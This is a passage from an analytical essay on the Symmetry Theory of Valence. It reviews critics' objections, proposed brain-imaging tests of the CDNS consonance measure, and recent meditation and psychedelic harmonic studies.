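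Byrnes then raised three more specific problems. One was that waves and symmetries carry little information, whereas people can tell arm pain from finger pain, breathlessness or guilt. Johnson answered that dissonance has a direction. When a fly lands in a spider's web, it disturbs a symmetrical structure, and the spider can work out from the vibrations where the fly is. This answer works reasonably well. Pulling any one corner of a square outward along its diagonal reduces its symmetries from 8 to 2, but the new shape still shows which corner moved. Similarly, the whole object could represent where it hurts, while its symmetry represents only how much it hurts.

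Another participant explicitly separated "what is the problem?" from "how bad is it?", which might need only a single number. Byrnes said he believed this too and had meant only that STV seemed to have trouble with it. In 2019, Vaniver, a commenter who had discussed the theory with Johnson in person, had proposed that harmonics might distinguish hunger from thirst if each were a different shortage of consonant energy or a different dissonance. STV would then require both to have the right numerical relations among their frequencies, whereas an ordinary control system needs only a separate signal for each.

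Byrnes next questioned how a neuron could detect a pattern that covers the whole brain. Suffering affects what people say and do, so he argued that information about it must reach the circuits that control speech and movement. To detect the harmonics, a neuron would need inputs from all over the brain and complicated timing circuits. If suffering were a particular chemical signal, evolution could simply connect it to whatever needed to respond.

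Johnson first said that STV is strictly a metaphysical claim, not one about brain dynamics, but added that he did not want to hide behind this. He suggested that brains follow "symmetry gradients", moving towards greater symmetry at several scales at once. Small regions would follow local gradients, larger circuits broader ones, and the whole brain a global one. He admitted that the interaction between scales was far from simple, but said the idea gave "at least a hint" of how information might travel between them.

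The Mario patterns show when this could work. A single bit is no help in telling the patterns apart, because half the bits are ones in both. Two neighbouring bits are much more useful, since neighbours always differ in 10101010 but differ at only one of the seven boundaries in 11110000. Real neurons can also respond more strongly when several inputs arrive together. So a local circuit could detect part of a global pattern if the same kind of order appeared at small scales, as Johnson suggested to Byrnes. It could not detect a clash between two distant regions that were each orderly inside. Another commenter proposed a physical route, in which brain-wide harmonics influence neurons through electromagnetic fields, but did not explain how a field would make a person withdraw a hand or say "ouch".

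The last problem is the reverse: how could torture, which reaches the brain as specific nerve signals, systematically affect brain-wide harmonics? Johnson thought his answer about gradients covered this too. That answer may explain how a local disturbance spreads, but not why torture would disturb the harmony while a caress, which also reaches the brain as local nerve signals, would improve it. If evolved pain circuits make the difference, much of the explanation of why torture hurts lies in those circuits, where Byrnes had been looking for it.

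Johnson suggested that he and Byrnes could both be right at different levels, because STV describes how valence is physically implemented. Gómez Emilsson also places symmetry at this level and says that evolution recruited differences in valence to help brains make better predictions. Johnson repeated his complaint that nobody knows what makes something a pleasure centre. Byrnes would start from the effects of pleasure, such as making a person more likely to choose, continue or repeat an activity, and would call any mechanism that causes all of them a pleasure centre. Byrnes (2023) later developed his own account in a series on valence, in which *Valence & Normativity* gives valence a central role in desires, preferences and values.

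One of STV's defenders objected that such a mechanism would still not explain why pleasure feels like anything. Byrnes declined to argue the point. He was confident he could explain, in outline, why people describe their experiences as they do, but expected the defender to say that this missed the nature of experience altogether. Much of the dispute is about whether a complete account of behaviour and reports would also explain experience. If it would, Johnson's symmetry adds nothing to the explanation unless it takes part in the brain's computation.

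### Why dissonance should hurt

Abby Hoskin, then a doctoral student in neuroscience and psychology at Princeton, asked Johnson in the EA Forum discussion why dissonance should feel bad, and why synchrony between brain areas with entirely different functions would make anyone feel better. She pointed out that asynchrony can be useful because it helps the brain keep similar memories apart. She could see why a brain should reduce errors in its predictions, but not why it should reduce dissonance.

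Johnson answered that asynchrony brings burdens of complexity and self-regulation that harmony does not, and that "dissonant systems shake themselves apart". He drew a parallel with free energy, a quantity related to prediction error that brains minimize in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory. Hoskin asked whether he meant that dissonant neural networks destroy themselves and that people feel this as suffering. Johnson said the parallel was a new idea of Gómez Emilsson's, and that he could not share all the details before they published it.

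The mechanical image does not obviously support Johnson's theory. Soldiers break step on bridges because a regular tread that matches the bridge's natural frequency can be more dangerous than an irregular one. Holly Elmore, another participant, made a similar point about seizures, in which too many neurons stop performing their separate functions and do the same thing at once. Someone replied that seizures can be blissful. Elmore agreed, but said that whether they are blissful or terrifying depends on where in the brain they occur.

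Hoskin then asked, as a concrete example, why asynchronous firing between the area that recognizes written words and the area that recognizes faces would cause suffering or result from it. Johnson now distinguished asynchrony from dissonance. He said asynchronous rhythms may simply be uncorrelated, while dissonant rhythms interact strongly. He mentioned a paper that identifies the golden ratio, about 1.618, as the frequency ratio at which two rhythms interact least.

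This answers Hoskin's memory example, because keeping memories apart may require only rhythms that don't interfere with each other. It also undercuts Johnson's first answer, which had blamed asynchrony. He had no specific explanation for the two brain areas, but he expected dissonance in one place to spread to others, as one person tripping in a line makes others trip. Hoskin replied that she had asked how dissonance causes suffering, not how it causes more dissonance. She thought he was mistaken to treat the brain as a musical instrument and to assume that clashing oscillations feel bad because clashing chords sound bad.

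Johnson had already told Elmore that equating symmetry with pleasure was a "huge, huge, huge jump" that none of his premises required. He called it his best educated guess after about seven years of thought. When Hoskin found this "incredibly unsatisfying", he appealed to the philosophy of science, replying that nobody can say why gravity exists or why the speed of light has the value it does, and that the link between symmetry and pleasure might be another such brute fact. He quoted the physicist Frank Wilczek's description of how modern physicists propose highly symmetrical equations and then check whether nature uses them. Johnson wrote that STV would be true "because it would be beautiful" and would extend a kind of beauty that has proved useful in physics. He acknowledged that this was probably not the sort of answer she wanted.

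Johnson is right that an identity needs no mechanism connecting its two sides; nobody has to explain how H₂O produces water. But chemists accept that identity because the structure of H₂O explains what water does, such as why it dissolves salt and boils at an unusually high temperature for so small a molecule. The symmetry of an experience would similarly have to explain why pain distracts people and makes them withdraw. Shulman and Byrnes had asked for this explanation, and the appeal to brute facts does not provide it. The physicists Wilczek describes justify their brute facts in the second step, by checking them.

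### One property or many mechanisms

In 2019, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought human brains probably encode valence through "a bunch of complicated interconnected mechanisms" rather than something that looks simple in a brain scan. Even if symmetry did track pleasure in humans, he would be extremely surprised if every conscious system that learns and pursues goals had to work that way.

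Vaniver shared his doubts and suggested that symmetry might be a sign of something good and important, such as focus, without being what feeling good is. Evolution could easily favour brains that regulate themselves well, and symmetry might be a by-product. Johnson called this a great description of the case in which STV is false but his STHR, the theory that brains seek symmetry, is true. He admitted that telling the two theories apart would be tricky.

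Johnson replied to Shlegeris that the objection seemed to presuppose functionalism, and referred him to his own 2017 critique of the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that studied how to reduce suffering. The critique focused on the writings of the group's co-founder Brian Tomasik, who regards consciousness as a loose category, like "table", that people apply to certain kinds of computation. Johnson argued that if suffering has no objective definition, as this view implies, nothing can settle disputes about it. In one such dispute, Tomasik believes that many animals suffer, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also sees minds as computations, is confident that they do not.

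Johnson thought a deeper problem was that no fact determines which computation a physical object performs. If someone shakes a bag of popcorn, the moving kernels simulate torture under some contrived interpretation, but not under others. A functionalist can reply that a system performs a computation only if it would also have given the right results for other inputs. A chess computer would have responded differently to a different move, but someone who matches popcorn to a simulation afterwards can't say what another shake would have computed. Tomasik can't give this reply as easily, because he concedes that the computation a system performs has no objective meaning, although he considers some interpretations more natural than others.

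Johnson's critique is therefore a stronger objection to Tomasik's version than to functionalism in general. It also doesn't answer Shlegeris, because valence could be an objective physical property and still be complicated. STV is meant to settle disputes about suffering, but it can't yet do so either. To decide whether a dog is in pain, Johnson would need the mathematical object that represents the dog's experience and an agreed measure of its symmetry.

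In the same 2019 thread, Johnson said he would rather argue physics than metaphysics whenever he can, and he expected successful predictions to persuade people where philosophy had failed. A commenter named Matthew replied that he could accept any such prediction, keep its mathematics and delete the word "valence". Johnson agreed, but said Matthew would lose the way of thinking that had generated the prediction. Matthew thought the mathematics alone would be enough to generate the prediction.

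## The demand for evidence and what a test could show

In 2019 Johnson put the chance that STV is true at roughly 80 percent and hoped to validate or falsify it within a year if certain research partnerships came through. Buck Shlegeris quoted these claims on the EA Forum as reasons to doubt Johnson's judgement. He called QRI's work "crank philosophy", though he said the institute's members knew much more neuroscience than he did. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that STV would not "usher in a new science and era of emotional well-being", as Johnson had hoped.

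### Johnson's odds

Johnson replied that he held the 80 percent loosely and had meant it to start a conversation. He then broke it down, giving qualia formalism at least an 80 percent chance, STV 95 percent if formalism is right, and the brain proxy 70 percent as measured by CDNS, QRI's consonance score for brain scans. The first two figures multiply to 76 percent, and all three to about 53 percent.

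The 95 percent is the surprising figure. It covers the step from formalism to symmetry, which Johnson himself later called a huge jump.

He also thought STV had little competition. As he understood it, the best way to estimate people's reported valence from functional MRI (fMRI) used correlations between brain regions and explained about 16 percent of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 between estimate and report. Johnson expected to do much better, based on QRI's informal estimates of coherence in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Two years later he said that QRI had tried various measures of coherence on EEG and found all of them inadequate.

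The wager stalled over its terms. Shlegeris wanted to bet that the theory as a whole was wrong, but he couldn't tell which of QRI's predictions would come true for unrelated reasons. He offered to bet if a neuroscientist he trusted found the predictions unlikely. Johnson said that QRI had looked for someone to review its work adversarially, but that the only suitable person was unavailable.

Another commenter noted that QRI's questions on the forecasting site Metaculus were precise but had little bearing on STV, because most concerned the prospects of particular drugs. The commenter preferred Johnson's newer prediction that low-frequency harmonics should carry much less energy after trauma and much more during therapeutic use of psychedelics, such as MDMA therapy. *Connectome-harmonic decomposition of human brain activity reveals dynamical repertoire re-organization under LSD* (Atasoy, Roseman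 and colleagues, 2017) reported that LSD had the opposite effect in 12 healthy volunteers, reducing the energy in low-frequency harmonics and increasing it in high-frequency ones. The study did not test MDMA in therapy, so the prediction remains open. But because the prediction concerns the amount of energy at low frequencies rather than consonance, it could come true even if the brain proxy failed.

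### Hoskin's experiment

In *A Primer on the Symmetry Theory of Valence*, Johnson wrote that QRI had "a full empirical theory of suffering". He claimed that dissonance in the brain and suffering always occur together. In the EA Forum comments, Abby Hoskin, who does fMRI research, proposed a simple test, which was to scan people while they did things that made them suffer and things that made them feel peaceful, and see how CDNS changed. She said that such evidence would change her mind, and found it bizarre that Johnson had not led with it if he had it. She added that scanning was free for researchers at Princeton, and that QRI listed several people from Princeton on its team.

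Johnson had no published data, but he said that the first results looked fairly promising and that he hoped to have a paper under review in six months. QRI had written the CDNS algorithm but still needed to validate it on audio samples before applying it to brains with much confidence. Atasoy had not released her code, so QRI had to rebuild her method, relying mostly on volunteers. These obstacles explain the delay well enough, but the theory is not yet a full empirical theory because CDNS has not been validated.

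Hoskin also asked why QRI did not use EEG, which is much cheaper than fMRI and records electrical activity directly. fMRI measures the oxygen that fairly large patches of neurons consume. Johnson answered that QRI's analysis needs the strength of each brain-wide harmonic, but scalp electrodes pick up a mixture of signals from many places. He said that tracing each signal to its source, known as source localisation, was still unsolved at the resolution he needed. Hoskin said she didn't know enough about calculating harmonics from EEG to judge how feasible it was. Johnson hoped that someone would find an EEG test of STV that did not require harmonics.

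fMRI has the opposite weakness. A scanner typically takes one image of the whole brain every two or three seconds, too slow to follow rhythms of several cycles per second. To calculate which harmonics clash, QRI would have to take their frequencies from a model of the brain's wiring instead of measuring them.

Johnson planned to use recordings of extreme pleasure. He had access to jhana data from the meditation researcher Daniel Ingram and from Harvard, and to MDMA data from Imperial College London. He avoided extreme suffering because his team felt better analysing pleasure and because he expected pleasant states to be more stable, which suits a slow scanner. But recordings of pleasure alone can't test the claim that suffering is dissonance.

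Hoskin's comparison also needs refining, because people who suffer are often more agitated than people at peace. QRI's *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* (2020) describes emotions largely by two dimensions, valence and arousal. An experiment to separate them would need calm and excited versions of both pleasant and unpleasant states: contentment, elation, gloom and panic. If CDNS differed only between the calm states and the excited ones, it would be measuring arousal.

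A participant, Linch, suggested forecasting questions to bring out the disagreement. One was whether the work would gather 3,000 citations, which Linch thought a fair expectation if STV was true, since the theory would amount to a new subfield. Johnson thought that unlikely and preferred to count endorsements from distinguished scientists or devices inspired by STV. Either could happen even if STV were false, as Johnson partly acknowledged when he added that it might be "false but generative".

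Several participants accused Johnson of condescending to Hoskin, and Johnson and Hoskin both edited some of their comments. He eventually told her that she was right to ask for data and that he wished he had some to send. He also said that the importance of harmonics in organising brain activity was "a live hypothesis, not established fact". Hoskin found his later answers much clearer. She agreed that activity in certain brain areas might make pleasure or suffering more likely, and that researchers could test this, but she saw no evidence linking suffering to dissonance.

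### Bliss on an EEG

Gómez Emilsson did cite a published study in the same discussion, Dennison's *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* (2019), which used EEG recordings of Buddhist meditators practising jhana. He thought the smoothly repeating patterns in the recordings closely matched the meditators' bliss and their descriptions of simplicity and smoothness. Some of the activity resembled a seizure but, he said, had a harmonic structure that normal seizures lack. QRI had seen something similar in other very pleasant meditative states and hoped to publish it in 2022.

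The match is suggestive, but a harmonic structure is easy to produce. Any sharp wave that repeats three times a second has components at 3, 6, 9 and 12 Hz and so on. Absence seizures, in which a person goes blank for several seconds, typically show a regular rhythm at about that rate, and they are not known to be blissful. Gómez Emilsson could reply that a person who has gone blank feels nothing. To settle the matter, someone would have to score recordings of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant experiences by the same rule, without knowing which was which.

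Jhana also has a more conventional explanation. Hagerty and colleagues (2013), in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, recorded one meditator with fMRI and EEG and interpreted the results as evidence that he was stimulating his own reward system. Johnson can accept this, because he thinks pleasure centres work by tuning the whole brain towards harmony. Activity in the reward system during jhana is therefore compatible with both explanations.

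Gómez Emilsson also offered introspective evidence. He described the "buzz" of MDMA as beautiful and harmonious, and that of the psychedelic DOB as harsh and dissonant. But people often call a feeling harmonious because they like it, and someone who already believes STV has another reason to choose that word.

### Imaging studies since 2021

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared CDNS with people's ratings of how pleasant they feel. The Qualia Research Institute's page on STV cites *Principia Qualia* and a private conversation with Johnson in 2024, but no experiment. *Michael Johnson*, an online biography, lists five selected publications up to 2023, none of them an imaging study. Johnson does not seem to have published results from the tests in his 2023 paper.

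Other researchers have come close to running the experiment. Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, scanned 20 experienced meditators as they moved through eight stages of jhana. For comparison, the same people recalled the past week and counted down from 10,000 in fives. The researchers then broke the brain activity down into 200 harmonics derived from the shape of the cortex, whereas Atasoy derives hers from the brain's wiring.

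On average, the harmonics had less power during jhana than during the ordinary tasks. Power fell over the first five stages and then recovered. The meditators rated their bliss in the first two stages, and Yang and colleagues found no association between these ratings and the harmonics' mean power or energy.

These results don't refute the brain proxy, because mean power doesn't measure consonance. If every harmonic lost half its power, the pairwise rule behind CDNS would halve both consonance and dissonance, leaving their ratio unchanged. The results do count slightly against Gómez Emilsson's prediction that consonant power rises with euphoria, since less total power leaves less to be consonant. The lack of an association with bliss is also weak evidence. In a group of 20 meditators who each contribute one data point, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant.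 A study of that size would probably miss a correlation of 0.4, the strength Johnson attributed to existing fMRI methods.

If QRI had access to the recordings, it could apply CDNS to them and compare the scores with the bliss ratings. Yang and colleagues say that others may request the data, subject to hospital approval. A positive result would still be ambiguous, because jhana combines pleasure with intense concentration. When the researchers compared their brain maps with maps from thousands of earlier studies, attention was among the strongest matches.

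Members of the same Harvard group have studied advanced meditation in other ways. In *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation*, Treves, Yang and colleagues (2025) scanned one meditator through 27 runs of jhana and looked for recurring patterns of connectivity. In *Brain criticality and advanced meditation "cessation" events*, van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues (2026), including Ingram, examined EEG around moments when a meditator lost consciousness and then felt unusually clear. They measured how close brain activity was to a balance between order and disorder. Neither study used consonance as its main measure.

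Atasoy's harmonics have become a more established research tool. In *N,N-dimethyltryptamine effects on connectome harmonics, subjective experience and comparative psychedelic experiences* (2025), Vohryzek, Luppi and colleagues, including Atasoy, analysed scans of 17 people given the fast-acting psychedelic DMT. Energy shifted from low-frequency to high-frequency harmonics, as it does under LSD, psilocybin and ketamine, and spread more evenly across them. In the 14 people whose recordings were steady enough, this spread rose and fell with their minute-by-minute ratings of the experience's intensity.

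The ratings measured intensity, and an intense trip can be pleasant or unpleasant. Still, the study shows that harmonics can track some aspect of experience from minute to minute, as CDNS would have to. It also weakens an earlier hint in favour of STV, Atasoy's reported correlation between pleasant states and high-frequency harmonics. If drugs that can cause either bliss or terror all shift energy towards high frequencies, the shift alone is a poor sign of pleasure.

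Researchers also disagree about how much the harmonics depend on the brain's actual wiring. In *Does Connectome Harmonic Analysis pass the Spin Test?*, Vock, Grigis and colleagues present evidence that, with fewer than 100 harmonics, the method's ability to reconstruct resting brain activity does not depend on real anatomy. Vohryzek and colleagues used thousands of harmonics. When they scrambled the connections but kept the same number at each point, they no longer found the drop in low-frequency energy under DMT. Both results can be correct, because reconstructing resting brain activity and telling two brain states apart are different tasks. But they bear on Johnson's claim that the method has the strength of describing physical resonances in the brain's wiring. A CDNS study should repeat its analysis with scrambled wiring. If the link with pleasantness depends on the real wiring, it should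 weaken.

The MDMA research leaves a similar gap. *Alterations in brain network connectivity and subjective experience induced by psychedelics*, a 2024 review, includes a study of 25 people in which changes in connectivity correlated with intense and positive effects, but not significantly. Researchers had thought that reduced connectivity within brain networks might underlie the characteristic effects of hallucinogens such as LSD, but Müller, Holze and colleagues (2020), in *MDMA-induced changes in within-network connectivity contradict the specificity of these alterations*, found such changes under MDMA, which is not a hallucinogen. If CDNS rose under MDMA, QRI would likewise have to rule out a general effect of stimulant drugs.

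CDNS would also have to outperform simpler measures. *Decoding Naturalistic Emotion Dynamics from the Brain* (2026) reports that, in one of its models, brain networks became more integrated and compact during positive emotions and more segregated during negative ones. A network can be well integrated without being symmetric, so integration is a rival measure to CDNS, even if someone sympathetic to STV might call it harmony.

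### Success without the theory

Even if someone ran Hoskin's experiment and CDNS tracked pleasantness well, STV could still be false. Symmetry might only be a sign of focus, as Vaniver suggested, or a means of self-regulation, as in Johnson's fallback theory, STHR. In 2021 Johnson told Linch that STV and STHR could each be true or false, which made four possible cases.

Hoskin's comparison can't show whether the Symmetry Theory of Valence and STHR are both true or only STHR is, because consonance could accompany pleasantness in either case.

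Vaniver's example of focus is easier to test. A throbbing toe can absorb a person's whole attention, while someone dozing happily in the sun is hardly focused on anything. If consonance is high with the throbbing toe and low while dozing, it tracks focus, and if it is low with the toe and high while dozing, it tracks pleasantness. Vaniver also suggested that several energy distributions might each be consonant within themselves but dissonant with one another. He guessed that these would correspond to moods and not exactly to value. Researchers would therefore need to check whether equally consonant states also feel equally good.

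Johnson's own probabilities can show how much a test would matter. The calculation starts from the 76 percent probability he gives STV. It assumes that the experiment makes no errors and that his 70 percent is the probability that CDNS tracks pleasantness if STV is true. The answer then depends on how likely CDNS would be to track pleasantness if STV were false.

If that never happens, a success would prove the theory. A failure would leave it with a probability of

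(0.76 × 0.30) / (0.76 × 0.30 + 0.24 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

Suppose that CDNS would track pleasantness half the time even if STV were false, because of STHR or some other by-product. Both that figure and the 5 percent that represents a sceptic in the last row are invented.

| Initial probability of STV | Chance of success if STV is false | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
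| 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

In the second row, Johnson would still think STV more likely than not after a failure, because he could blame the proxy. Success would barely change his confidence or the sceptic's. The experiment would still be worth doing because it could establish whether CDNS measures pleasantness in people. To change minds about STV itself, researchers need results that would be unlikely if STV were false, such as the pleasure Gómez Emilsson expects when harmony is induced while the pleasure centres are inhibited.

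### Keeping the predictions

Matthew, the commenter who said he could keep STV's mathematics and delete the word "valence", doubted that any experiment could persuade him. He distinguished disputes about what will happen from disputes about how to interpret it. For example, Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, and most physicists prefer Einstein's because it is simpler. Matthew thought similar reasoning counted against STV. He believed that physical things have mathematical properties but no mental ones, so a version of STV that mentions only brain activity would predict just as much while assuming less.

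Johnson compared STV to a very early draft of Maxwell's equations. He said people in 1600 could reasonably doubt that lightning, static and magnetism had a common structure. He thought this doubt was less reasonable by 1862, which he gave as the year Maxwell published the equations, and has become even less reasonable as inventions have followed. Matthew answered that physicists had accommodated magnetism by adding mathematics, whereas Johnson adds a mental side to matter. Johnson rejected the charge of dualism and called his view monism, but he agreed that successful predictions would not force Matthew to change his metaphysics.

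For human patients, the disagreement might make little practical difference. Doctors could check CDNS against what people say they feel and then use it to measure those feelings, whichever interpretation they preferred. But Johnson also expected to extend the method to other animals, including insects, wherever researchers can work out the animal's wiring and the energy of its harmonics. Ants can't report what they feel, so to read an ant's score as pleasure or pain, a researcher would have to assume that the link found in humans also holds for ants. STV's core claim is Johnson's reason for thinking that it does.
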